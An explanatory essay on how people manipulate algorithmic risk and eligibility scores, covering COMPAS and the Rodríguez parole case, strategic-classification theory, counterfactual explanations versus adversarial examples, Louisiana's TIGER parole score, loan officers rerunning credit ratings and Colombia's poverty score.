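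Other risk tools do score attitudes. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, gives the example of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which has items for an "unfavorable attitude toward convention" and for criminal acquaintances. A person who convincingly pretends to respect convention could lower their total score. Karp argues that such items correlate only weakly with recidivism and make the tools less accurate, and that agencies should stop turning attitudes into numbers until there is a sound way to do it. A comparison reported in the company's guide supports her doubts about measurement. Researchers found a correlation of only 0.20 between the attitude scales of COMPAS and the LSI-R, compared with 0.64 for criminal history. The company says that weakly correlated scales measure different aspects of the same thing.

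### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The best-documented case of a single answer changing a COMPAS score involves an official's opinion. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer working with the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described Glenn Rodríguez's case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Police arrested Rodríguez at 16 for his part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. By 2016 he had spent about 26 years in prison, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction.

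In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing among its reasons his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct", which is separate from the two recidivism scores. New York's version of COMPAS used two inputs to assess prison misconduct, the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The prison's rehabilitation coordinator had ticked "yes".

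Rodríguez didn't know the weights, but prisoners with similar backgrounds let him see their results. One man's form matched his except for question 19. He also noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores, because their evaluators had ticked "no". Then another prisoner with a "yes" got a reassessment in which only that answer changed, and that prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1.

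Rodríguez complained in writing to a supervisor. In September 2016 the coordinator replied that "the question surrounding your disciplinary should be changed" and that the original assessment shouldn't go to the board again, but no new assessment followed. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance and wrote to lawyers, including Wexler, who received his letter in early January 2017. Later that month he went before the board with the same high score, and this time the board granted parole. He left prison in mid-May, according to Wexler's shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017).

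Retellings often confuse two details. It was another prisoner's score that fell from 8 to 1, and Rodríguez's own score never changed. The disputed entry was an evaluator's opinion, although Rudin and colleagues cite the case as one of "incorrect criminal history data". Wexler writes in The New York Times that Rodríguez couldn't explain the effect of the error or persuade anyone to correct it, but in Washington Monthly she describes how he worked out the effect and got the coordinator to agree that the answer was wrong. Both accounts agree that nobody corrected the score before his second hearing.

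The reassessment is much stronger evidence than the comparison between two men's forms, because it changed one answer for one man, while two prisoners can differ in ways that a quick look at their forms would miss. However, Wexler heard about the reassessment from Rodríguez, and her article includes no copy of either form. If the account is right, the other prisoner had a flip set of one input, which he couldn't change himself. Nothing suggests that the coordinator meant to harm Rodríguez, so this looks like an error or a harsh judgment rather than manipulation. But an official who wanted to raise a prisoner's misconduct score could have done so by ticking the same box.

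The case shows less about parole decisions. The board refused Rodríguez parole in July and released him after the January hearing, although his score hadn't changed, so the score alone didn't decide the outcome. The score may still have delayed his release by several months.

### Reconstructing the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out the COMPAS formula using records from Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica, and probation data from the county clerk. They began with age. The two age terms in the company's equation are the only ones that lower the score, so the lowest possible score at any given age should belong to somebody who was first arrested at that age and has the least risky answer to everything else. If the data contain at least one such person for most ages, the lowest scores on a chart of score against age show the effect of age alone.

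Those lowest scores lay on a curve, not on the straight line that the equation as written would produce. For the violence score, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by about 0.205 up to age 21, by 0.07 between 21 and about 34, and by 0.026 after about 48, so a year makes about eight times as much difference at 20 as at 50.

An example in the company's guide allows a rough check of the Broward curve. An invented man aged 51, first arrested at 33, has a violence score in decile 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would be in decile 8, which on the guide's national cut-points means a raw score between 1.0 and 1.5 higher. The Broward curve gives a rise of 1.33 from age 51 to age 25.

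On the curve, an 18-year-old with the least risky answer to every other question would have a raw violence score of about −1.88. Low risk ends at −2.0 on the national cut-points, so an 18-year-old could not get a low rating with any set of answers. A 19-year-old could score as low as −2.08, which is low risk, but one or two unfavourable answers might raise the score out of that range. Broward County may use a different norm group, which would change the cut-points.

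Next, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the effect of age and tried to predict the rest of each score from criminal history. They could predict surprisingly little of it, and concluded that both scores appeared to depend only weakly on criminal history. But they had none of the twelve answers on work and education or the ten on drugs and alcohol, so those answers probably account for some of the unexplained part. If the survey answers do carry more weight than criminal history, defendants can change their scores more than the company's emphasis on past offending suggests.

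Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the company, wrote that the equation in the guide was an informal description for practitioners and that discussing "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. They also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges, so the two counts can differ widely.

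In their reply to commentators, Rudin and colleagues took the remark about transformations as a sign that they were right about age. They asked how practitioners were supposed to know that an equation wasn't meant literally. The objection about arrests was stronger. When they repeated part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score. The finding on age has held up well, but the finding that criminal history hardly matters is doubtful. Nobody outside the company and its customers can settle it without the weights or the missing answers.

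### Long records with low scores

The Broward data also include people with long records and very low violence scores. Rudin and colleagues list more than a dozen under invented names. "Brandon Jackel" had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and scored 1. "Randy Walkman" had 24 arrests and a past charge of first-degree murder, and scored 3. The researchers argue that such low scores should be impossible unless someone entered inputs incorrectly or left some out.

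The company's guide explains such cases differently. The invented 51-year-old is in the top decile for history of violence, with five relevant arrests, but his violence score is only 3 because of his age, late first arrest and clean record on probation. These factors could explain some of the Broward cases. They fit "Jackel" less well, because Jackel had over four times as many arrests and a lower score. The published list doesn't give ages, so readers can't check how much of the difference age explains.

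Lying by defendants is unlikely to explain any of them. False answers about school and work can at most remove the points those questions would have added. A score can fall below the level that a person's age and record alone produce only if somebody changes the age or the record, or enters them incorrectly.

Ordinary mistakes are probably common. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, independently of each other, the chance of at least one error among the 26 behind the violence score is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23 percent. Many such errors would not change the category. But Rudin and colleagues describe a California case, with a simpler tool, in which somebody entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial.

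### Tests for lying and careless answers

The Lie Scale, one of two built-in checks in COMPAS on how people answer, looks for answers that are too good to be true. It includes questions about feeling unhappy or angry that offer "never" as an option. Almost everybody has felt unhappy sometimes, so a person who answers "never" is probably lying or not paying attention. A pattern of extreme answers triggers an alert for staff.

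The Random Responding Test checks for carelessness by comparing 37 pairs of items that people usually answer in related ways. Someone who ticks boxes without reading will produce many unusual combinations of answers. Careless answers are a real risk in prisons, where many people read poorly and some have little interest in the form.

The company set the cutoff for the test for random answering to flag the most inconsistent 5 percent of respondents. In the group used to set the cutoff, the test would have flagged about 5 percent of people even if everybody had answered carefully. If 20 percent had answered at random, it would have caught at most a quarter of them. The guide gives no figure for how many liars the Lie Scale catches.

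Neither test is suited to catching the lie that would help a defendant most. A defendant who invents a job can avoid being flagged by the Lie Scale by admitting to feeling angry sometimes, and by the random test by giving consistent answers about work. The tests also can't catch a false entry by an official, since they are based on patterns in the defendant's own answers.

An alert can still affect supervision, because the guide lists concerns about either test as a reason for staff to override the recommended level, along with gang membership and the seriousness of the offence. Someone could therefore face stricter supervision after a clumsy attempt to look good, or after misreading a question and answering it honestly.

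The company also reports that people get similar scores when they take the questionnaire twice. An independent study in California found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two sets of COMPAS scale scores, compared with 0.64 for the LSI-R. This is good evidence that the scales are stable but little evidence that people answer honestly, since a person who invents the same job both times also gets the same score.

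### Do defendants lower their scores by lying?

Defendants have an opportunity to lower their COMPAS scores by lying, and a favourable category can benefit them greatly. The company's documents show that unverified answers can enter both recidivism scores, and its validity tests would miss many plausible lies. But the company's guides, the Broward analysis and Wexler's reporting do not document any defendant who lowered a score in real use by giving a false answer. The Rodríguez case shows that changing one input can greatly change a score, but that change corrected an input from an official.

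Experiments can fill only part of this gap. In studies such as Gillard and Rogers's *Denial of Risk* (2015), researchers ask offenders to make themselves look good on risk measures. Such studies can show what people can do when asked, but not how many defendants try it when their liberty is at stake and a lie could count against them. Results from one questionnaire also may not apply to another, because tools differ in how much they take from records. On COMPAS, the same false answers about drugs might lower the general score without changing the violence score.

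Researchers could test the effect of false answers directly by comparing what people said about jobs, school and treatment on completed COMPAS forms with payroll, school and clinic records, then having the agency rescore every form that disagreed. This would show how many people had crossed a threshold because of false answers. It would not show how many of them had lied, because some would have misremembered their grades or lost a job since the interview.

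## Lying, correcting an error and changing one's circumstances

In the invented parole score, prisoner A is rated low risk once the employment answer changes from "unemployed" to "employed", whether or not the job is real. At least four events could explain the change.

| Event | Example | Is the new answer true? | Does A's chance of rearrest change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | A invents a job | No | No |
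| Correction | A had a job all along, but the interviewer ticked the wrong box | Yes | No |
| Helpful change | A starts a job that keeps A out of trouble | Yes | Yes, it falls |
| Cosmetic change | A starts a job that makes no difference to A's behaviour | Yes | No |

To tell a correction from a cosmetic change, we need to ask a third question, whether the old answer was true. A correction replaces a false answer, so it usually makes the score a better guide to A's risk, while a cosmetic change replaces one true answer with another and makes the score a worse guide.

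False answers and cosmetic changes both count as manipulation because neither changes the person's actual risk, but only false answers are lies. The definition of manipulation needs an exception for corrections, because read literally it would also cover a prisoner who asks an official to fix a mistake, as Glenn Rodríguez did.

The question about risk concerns only the change itself, not the effects of the decision that follows. Rhett Covington, a Louisiana corrections official quoted in the Louisiana State University article *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), argues that heavy supervision makes low-risk people more likely to reoffend because it takes them away from jobs and social life. If so, a low-risk person who lied to get lighter supervision might reoffend less as a result. The answer would still be false, and the benefit would come from the lighter supervision.

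### Does a job prevent arrests?

A causal diagram shows where the four events differ. It has five boxes: "steadiness", "has a job", "employment answer", "score" and "new arrest". An arrow from one box to another means that changing the first changes the second. Arrows run from "has a job" to "employment answer", and from there to "score". "Steadiness" stands for habits that nobody records. It has arrows to both "has a job" and "new arrest", because steady people find work more easily and get into less trouble. There may also be an arrow from "has a job" to "new arrest".

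Lying changes the answer to the employment question but not whether the person has a job. Correcting an error makes the answer match the job that A already has. Starting work changes the person's actual employment, but this lowers the risk of arrest only if employment has a causal effect on arrest, which is doubtful.

Past records may not show whether having a job lowers a parolee's risk of rearrest. Suppose that police rearrest 30 percent of parolees with jobs and 50 percent of those without. Perhaps a job cuts the risk by 20 percentage points. Or perhaps jobs have no effect, and steady people are simply more likely to have them. The rearrest rates would be the same if steady people had a risk of 20 percent and unsteady people 60 percent, and if three-quarters of the employed but only a quarter of the unemployed were steady. Employment predicts rearrest equally well under both explanations,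 so a developer who looked only at accuracy would include it either way. But A's new job lowers A's risk only under the first explanation, and is a cosmetic change under the second.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use diagrams of this kind to define the difference between improvement and gaming. They compare a person's expected outcome after responding to a rule with the outcome expected for the same person otherwise. For a person with record x and a rule f, the improvement is

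I(f; x) = E[Y after responding to f | x] − E[Y | x]

Here Y could be 1 for a person who avoids arrest and 0 for one who doesn't, and E means the expected value. If a job raises A's chance of avoiding arrest from 50 to 70 percent, the improvement is 0.2, but if A invents the job, the improvement is 0. Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if the average improvement across the population is above zero, and encourages gaming otherwise. Because this is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many people respond to it by lying.

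Dropping every input that has no effect on the outcome can be a mistake. Suppose the score counts a reference from an employer. The reference itself doesn't prevent arrests, but if the easiest way to get a good one is to work reliably, people will do that.

Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example. An input X affects the outcome, so that Y = X + noise, and another input Z is only a sign of the outcome, so that Z = Y + noise. The rule rewards Z alone. Changing X by a and Z by b costs

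½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

with the numbers scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response changes X, and therefore Y, by −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is −0.5, raising both inputs together is cheaper than their separate costs suggest, and the outcome improves by 0.5. If C₁₂ is zero, people change only Z and nothing improves.

Miller and colleagues also prove that a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement would have to work out cause and effect. Suppose such a method reported failure whenever no suitable rule was possible. A researcher who knew that employment and arrests were directly linked, but not which affected the other, could use it to find out. The researcher would name avoiding arrest as the outcome, assume that changing employment takes no effort and that any other change takes too much to be worthwhile, and run the method. It would find a suitable rule if employment affects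 arrests, and report failure if arrests affect employment, because changing employment could not then prevent an arrest.

The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that improves its effect on average. It also assumes there are no hidden common causes, such as steadiness, which would only make the problem harder. Good incentives are still possible. For example, a state could offer jobs at random to some people leaving prison and compare rearrest rates.

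Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the need for a causal diagram by assuming that people who change an input take on the average risk of those who already had the new value. A's risk would therefore fall to that of otherwise similar people with jobs, which is right only if jobs account for the whole difference in risk between the two groups. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) uses a causal diagram and sorts variables into those that affect the outcome, those that are only correlated with it and those that nobody observes.

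### When useful effort pays

Even if getting a real job lowers a person's risk, inventing one may be easier. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can make useful effort the better choice. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only the inputs these actions produce, so it has to base the reward on those inputs.

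The main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. In one version, a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to both scores. The same effort adds 3 points to the test score alone if spent cheating on the test, or 3 points to the homework score alone if spent copying answers from the internet. If only one score counts, the student gains most by cheating or copying to raise it. If both count equally and scores rise in proportion to effort, the student gains most by studying, which adds 4 points in total rather than 3.

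In general, the teacher can get the student to do nothing but study if

(studying's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect) + (studying's effect on homework ÷ copying's effect) ≥ 1

The left-hand side is the effort the student would need to get the same marks by cheating and copying. In the example it is 2/3 + 2/3, so it takes an hour and twenty minutes of tricks to match an hour of study. If each trick added 5 instead of 3, the total would be 4/5, and 48 minutes of tricks would match an hour of study. No grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get the student to study at all.

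Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a weighted sum can bring about any mix of effort that can be achieved by some rule that rewards higher inputs. A points table is therefore no worse than a more complicated model for this purpose.

If a parole score counts only a person's answer about work, that person has an incentive to invent a job. If the score also counted a supervisor's report and a record of paid rent, one real job could help with all three, while a liar would have to fake each separately.

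A score can also encourage real changes that do harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare score that counts a family's use of public services. Parents may avoid food aid or public housing for fear of looking high risk. Their records would be true and their scores lower, but their children could be worse off.

This approach requires the evaluator to know what each action achieves and which actions are worth encouraging. Miller and colleagues point out that this is itself causal knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) combines the two approaches by placing the inputs on a causal diagram, and finds that suitable rules can be hard to compute even when everyone knows the rule and the diagram.

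### Explanations and attacks

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ to produce a different decision. It can closely resemble an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool a model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates both with the same refused loan applicant. The counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer loan. To fool the model, the applicant could instead claim to own two more pets than they do, which the bank probably won't check.

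Researchers can find both by solving the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original record, x′ is the altered one and y is the desired decision. The distance d measures how much the record has changed, d′ measures how far the model's output is from y, and λ sets the balance between them.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, call one type of adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They add that, in practice, attacks tend to change many inputs slightly, whereas a useful explanation changes only a few and should describe a person who could exist. Their example of an impossible person comes from a model that predicts law students' grades from test scores, earlier grades and race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black. Using a simple distance measure, they found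 that one white student's above-average prediction would have been average with a race of 0.3 and slightly lower earlier grades.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent but different in what their inputs mean. People can understand a change in income but not a change in thousands of pixels. This distinction doesn't help much with risk scores, because "employed" means the same thing whether or not the applicant is lying.

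Under Freiesleben's stricter test, an adversarial example must make the model wrong, but a counterfactual explanation need not. Nobody could fool a perfect image classifier, but it would still have counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 is closest to any given picture of a 3. Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest record that gets a different decision, because a bigger change could include changes that don't affect the decision. An attacker only needs a record that is close enough.

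Misclassification works well as a test for adversarial images, because a 3 with a few altered pixels is still a 3. But a form that says "employed, two arrests" could accurately describe someone whom the model correctly rates as low risk. If another person submits the same form falsely, the rating is right for the record but wrong for that person. So a liar can fool even a model that rates every honest record correctly. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) rejects the misclassification test and instead treats counterfactuals as adversarial examples when the change is small enough.

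*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. It proves that, when the score is a weighted sum, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks give identical results with suitable settings. All three move the record straight to the decision boundary. For A, they produce the same impossible fractional changes as the distance formula.

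Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the explanation methods and attacks on real data, including COMPAS records, and ranked the inputs by how much each method changed them. When an explanation method and an attack worked in a similar way, their rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means the same order. For dissimilar methods applied to a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, the average was 0.65 to 0.71. To make the comparison with attacks fair, they let the explanation methods change every input. Methods meant for real applicants usually hold inputs such as age and race fixed, so their advice may look less like an attack.

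Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision maker could tell an attack from an explanation. The decision maker can't tell from the altered record alone. Meanwhile, researchers are combining work on attacks and explanations, as Freiesleben predicted. *ATEX-CF* (2026), for example, uses attack methods to generate explanations for models that analyse networks.

Even a correct explanation of the model may be poor advice. Freiesleben's applicant might take five years to earn the higher salary, and the bank might then refuse the loan because the applicant is older or because it now uses a different model.

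### Three hard cases

A defendant starts a real job a week before the hearing and plans to quit the day after. The answer "employed" is true and passes both of Wachter and colleagues' tests, because only one input changes and the new record describes a possible person. Whether the change is cosmetic depends on its effect, not on the defendant's plan to quit. Some people who take a job for show will like the wages and stay, and the job may then keep them out of trouble.

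Freiesleben's test can't settle the matter at the hearing, because nobody yet knows whether the defendant will reoffend. Even afterwards, a new arrest wouldn't prove that the low-risk rating was a mistake, since some people with a low risk reoffend. Part of the problem is the question itself, because if it asks only about current employment, a week's work counts as much as ten years'.

The Pennsylvania questionnaire that Greene and colleagues describe doesn't define a drug or alcohol "problem". Someone who drank heavily for a year might normally say yes. After learning that "yes" adds points, the same person might decide that one bad year doesn't count and say no. Neither answer is clearly false, so this isn't a lie, but it is manipulation because it lowers the score without changing the person's risk. Answers would at least be comparable if everyone chose the favourable reading, but if only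 some people know how the scoring works, they gain an advantage over equally risky people who don't.

Vague questions also make it hard to tell whether someone is correcting an error or changing an opinion. The official who reconsidered whether Rodríguez had "notable disciplinary issues" could have been doing either.

Some risk scores, including PATTERN, give credit for completing programmes. If an addiction course works even for people who attend only for the points, attending is a helpful change whatever their motive. But it may be hard to tell from past records whether the course works for them. People who enrolled before attendance earned points may have been unusually motivated, and their low rearrest rate may owe more to motivation than to the course. Once attendance earns points, less motivated people will enrol too, so the relevant figure is the course's effect on people who attend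 because of the points.

A parole board can also look for evidence of motive. WWNO's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’*, an investigation by Verite News and ProPublica, reports that when Alonzo Allen sought parole in Louisiana in 2021, his warden told the board that Allen had kept taking classes after he had earned the maximum time off his sentence for them. This is good evidence that Allen wanted more than the time off, though it doesn't show that the classes lowered his risk.

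### The argument for using only fixed inputs

An agency could try to avoid these problems by scoring people only on things they can't change. The argument for this goes as follows:

1. People manipulate a score by changing its inputs.
2. Nobody can change a fixed input, such as age or past arrests, in the time available.
3. So nobody can manipulate a score that uses only fixed inputs.
4. Such a score can still predict well.
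5. Leaving out the changeable inputs sacrifices nothing of comparable value.
6. So scores should use only fixed inputs.

The first three steps are sound if the inputs are fixed, but facts about the past aren't always fixed inputs. Work history, for example, may be based on what the prisoner reports. Clerks can also enter ages and arrests wrongly, so even a score that nobody can manipulate needs a way to correct errors.

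How much accuracy the fourth step loses depends on the outcome being predicted. In Cheon and colleagues' test on Twitter accounts, using only inputs that the account holder couldn't change left the model little better than guessing. The loss may be smaller for recidivism, since the three-item table from Broward County uses only age and past charges.

The fifth step is the weakest. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue against aiming for a rule that nobody's behaviour can affect, because it removes the incentive for useful effort along with the opportunity for gaming. In Miller and colleagues' terms, the improvement under such a rule is zero. Their definition would also class the rule as encouraging gaming, although nobody can game it. The rule also treats two people with the same past alike, even if one of them has since given up drugs and found steady work.

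### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana has come close to putting the argument into practice. The state corrections department worked with researchers at Louisiana State University to develop a risk score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). It was meant to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that they could be given counselling, therapy and job training. It also assessed needs, such as mental health problems and past drug use. Officials began using it in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several.

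Since August 2024, only prisoners with a low-risk TIGER score have been able to seek parole. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone imprisoned for a crime committed after 1 August 2024, so this rule mainly affects people who were already in prison. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

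According to WWNO, the inputs include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves don't count. Still, not every input is fixed. Prisoners could lie about their work history if the department relies on their own accounts of it. Disciplinary reports may count too, because the article attributes Allen's moderate-risk score partly to reports for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. If so, a guard's report can raise a prisoner's score even though good conduct can't lower it.

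LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question tool it replaced. The developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. Between 42 and 47 percent of parolees returned to prison within five years, so a prediction that nobody would return would be right 53 to 58 percent of the time. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, TIGER is a large improvement. Testing whether leaving out progress in prison makes TIGER less accurate would require comparing it with a version that counts such progress, rather than with a cruder tool.

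About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high score, although some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024, the parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. One was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was serving 20 years on drug charges. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Decades earlier, he had violated his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations count heavily in the score. Alexander said nothing he did could change his score.

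ProPublica counted 185 prisoners paroled under Governor Jeff Landry, who took office in January 2024, down 78 percent from 858 in the two years before. TIGER is only one reason for the drop. The same law also requires a unanimous board vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, and Landry appointed five new members to the seven-member board.

Some legal scholars doubt that the restriction is constitutional. The US Constitution forbids laws that make a sentence harsher after the fact, and Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. The restriction was still in force in mid-2026, when Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, wrote that the parole board's power had largely been ceded to an algorithm. No court ruling or repeal appears to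 have changed this by late 2026.

The law's opponents predict more violence in prison because inmates have less reason to behave well. The reported figures on parole don't test this prediction. Prisoners with low scores still need a clean disciplinary record and the board's approval, so they keep much of their incentive to behave. The loss of incentive falls mainly on people with moderate and high scores, whom the state considers most likely to reoffend and whom TIGER's designers most wanted to help.

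Fixed inputs do less damage when someone can also consider how a person has changed. Allen had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021, when the board could still look beyond the score and ask what he had done since his arrest. It voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, working full time as a truck driver, and hadn't violated his parole. One success doesn't prove that boards' judgments of risk are more accurate than scores, and prisoners can also use a hearing to pretend they have changed.

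## Who changes the inputs, and the traces it leaves near a threshold

People other than the person being scored can also choose the inputs. An employee may type them in, or a local politician may get them changed. The agency that owns the score can instead move the threshold and leave the inputs unchanged.

The best field evidence comes from a bank and two welfare programmes. It concerns real decisions with money at stake, unlike experiments in which offenders fake their answers on request.

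### Loan officers who try again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using a formula with five parts. Four were hard for a loan officer to influence: an outside credit score, a score for characteristics such as age and sex, and scores for any savings account and any existing loan at the bank. The fifth was a financial score calculated from the applicant's income, expenses, assets and debts, which the loan officer typed in. The computer rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff, and the officer couldn't overrule it.

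The officer could, however, change the figures and request a new rating. On 4 May 2009, for example, an officer entered a request for a €4,000 loan from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a net income of €1,900 a month. The rating was 12, one step short of the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the loan manually and changed the debts to €19,000, which gave a failing rating again, before changing them back to €10,000 and booking the loan. An officer might honestly correct €23,000 to €19,000, but it's hard to find an honest reason for then going back to €10,000.

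Berg and colleagues call each request for a rating a scoring trial. Officers ran 442,255 of them, or 1.83 per application. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application, so the customer of 4 May would appear there with €10,000 of debt. A separate risk management system stored every trial. Loan officers generally didn't know this, and the bank had rarely used the system.

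Officers had a good reason to keep trying because they could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times what an officer gained by improving a rating by one step, so crossing the cutoff mattered far more than any other improvement. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but nobody checked each loan before granting it.

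Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009, worried about the financial crisis, it tightened the cutoff to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The extra trials around 15 moved with the cutoff. If they had occurred only because applicants with ratings around 15 have complicated finances that take several attempts to enter, they should have stayed around 15.

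| | Cutoff 14 (to December 2008) | Cutoff 11 (from January 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trials when the first rating was exactly at the cutoff | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average trials when the first rating was one step too poor | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Defaults within a year at the cutoff rating, after one or two trials | 7.09% | 7.83% |
| Defaults within a year at the cutoff rating, after more than two trials | 12.15% | 10.11% |

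Applications first rated 12 were acceptable in 2008 but one step short of the cutoff in 2009, and they had 0.83 more trials on average after the change. Most of those first rated 15 or worse had fewer trials than before, probably because they were now too far from the cutoff to be worth the trouble. This fits the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, in which only people within a certain distance of the threshold change anything.

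The trials also show which inputs the officers changed. When an application failed at first, its rating improved by an average of 0.61 steps between the first trial and the last, compared with 0.02 steps when it passed at first. The improvement came from the financial score, while the four parts that officers could hardly influence showed no significant change. Officers also ran fewer trials for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on how they had used their accounts. Officers seem to have had less room for manipulation when ratings depended more on inputs they didn't control.

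To test whether officers who ran repeated trials were just correcting typing errors, Berg and colleagues looked at which loans were repaid. If the changes were honest corrections, a loan that reached a rating of 11 after four trials should be no riskier than one that reached it after a single trial. But loans at the cutoff rating defaulted more often when they had taken more than two trials, as the table shows. Further from the cutoff, where officers had no need to improve a rating, the gap almost vanished. It was about half a percentage point at a rating of 12 in 2008, and at a rating of 9 in the later period, loans with more trials defaulted slightly less often.

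Two further findings point to manipulation. Defaults were more common when officers ran their trials in quick succession, which left little time to check anything, and when they had reduced a customer's debts or expenses. Officers need a document to prove any income or assets they add, but they can reduce debts by just leaving one out.

Honest officers could produce part of the gap, though. If typing errors are equally likely to help or hurt an applicant, but officers recheck only failed applications, they will fix the errors that hurt and miss those that help. The loans approved this way will be somewhat riskier than their ratings suggest, even though every correction was accurate. This can't explain the loan of 4 May, and careful rechecking doesn't look like quick trials, but the extra defaults are still not an exact measure of deliberate falsification.

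The overall increase in defaults was moderate. Going from one trial to 2.63, an increase of one standard deviation, was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in a default rate of about 2.5 percent. Even among loans that needed more than two trials to reach the cutoff, about nine in ten borrowers did not default within a year, so a bank that rejected every such application would turn away many people who would have repaid.

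### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, local officials had the questionnaires and a political reason to change the answers. During the 1990s the government began giving each poor family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education and family make-up. The score measures present poverty instead of predicting an outcome, so it isn't strictly a risk score, but its threshold works in the same way. An urban family with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance.

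Colombia's central government supplied the questionnaire and the computer program that calculated the score, but each municipality sent out its own interviewers and processed the answers itself. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in towns and cities, roughly 40 percent of the country's population.

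In the early years many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians arranged unusually large numbers of interviews around elections. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials learned how the formula worked. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the threshold of 47, with many more families just below it than just above it.

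To find out how the scores had been manipulated, Camacho and Conover recalculated them from the recorded answers. In most cases the results matched, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. The exceptions were a few municipalities with many scores of zero, which no set of answers could produce. Somebody there must have entered the score directly or altered it afterwards.

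They also searched for municipalities where an unusually high share of families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97 percent scored below 47, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. The similarity alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because poor neighbours in similar houses would honestly give similar answers and get low scores. The break at 47 makes it more suspicious, since copying one successful questionnaire is an easy way to get many families across a threshold.

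Camacho and Conover tested whether the break could have come from a recession that made more families poor, or from a quirk of the formula that produced few scores just above 47, rather than from cheating. They applied the same formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which families had nothing to gain from a low score, and the distribution was smooth in all three. It is also unlikely that interviewers had simply become better at finding poor families. The numbers of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and better targeting would not easily explain a break at one exact score.

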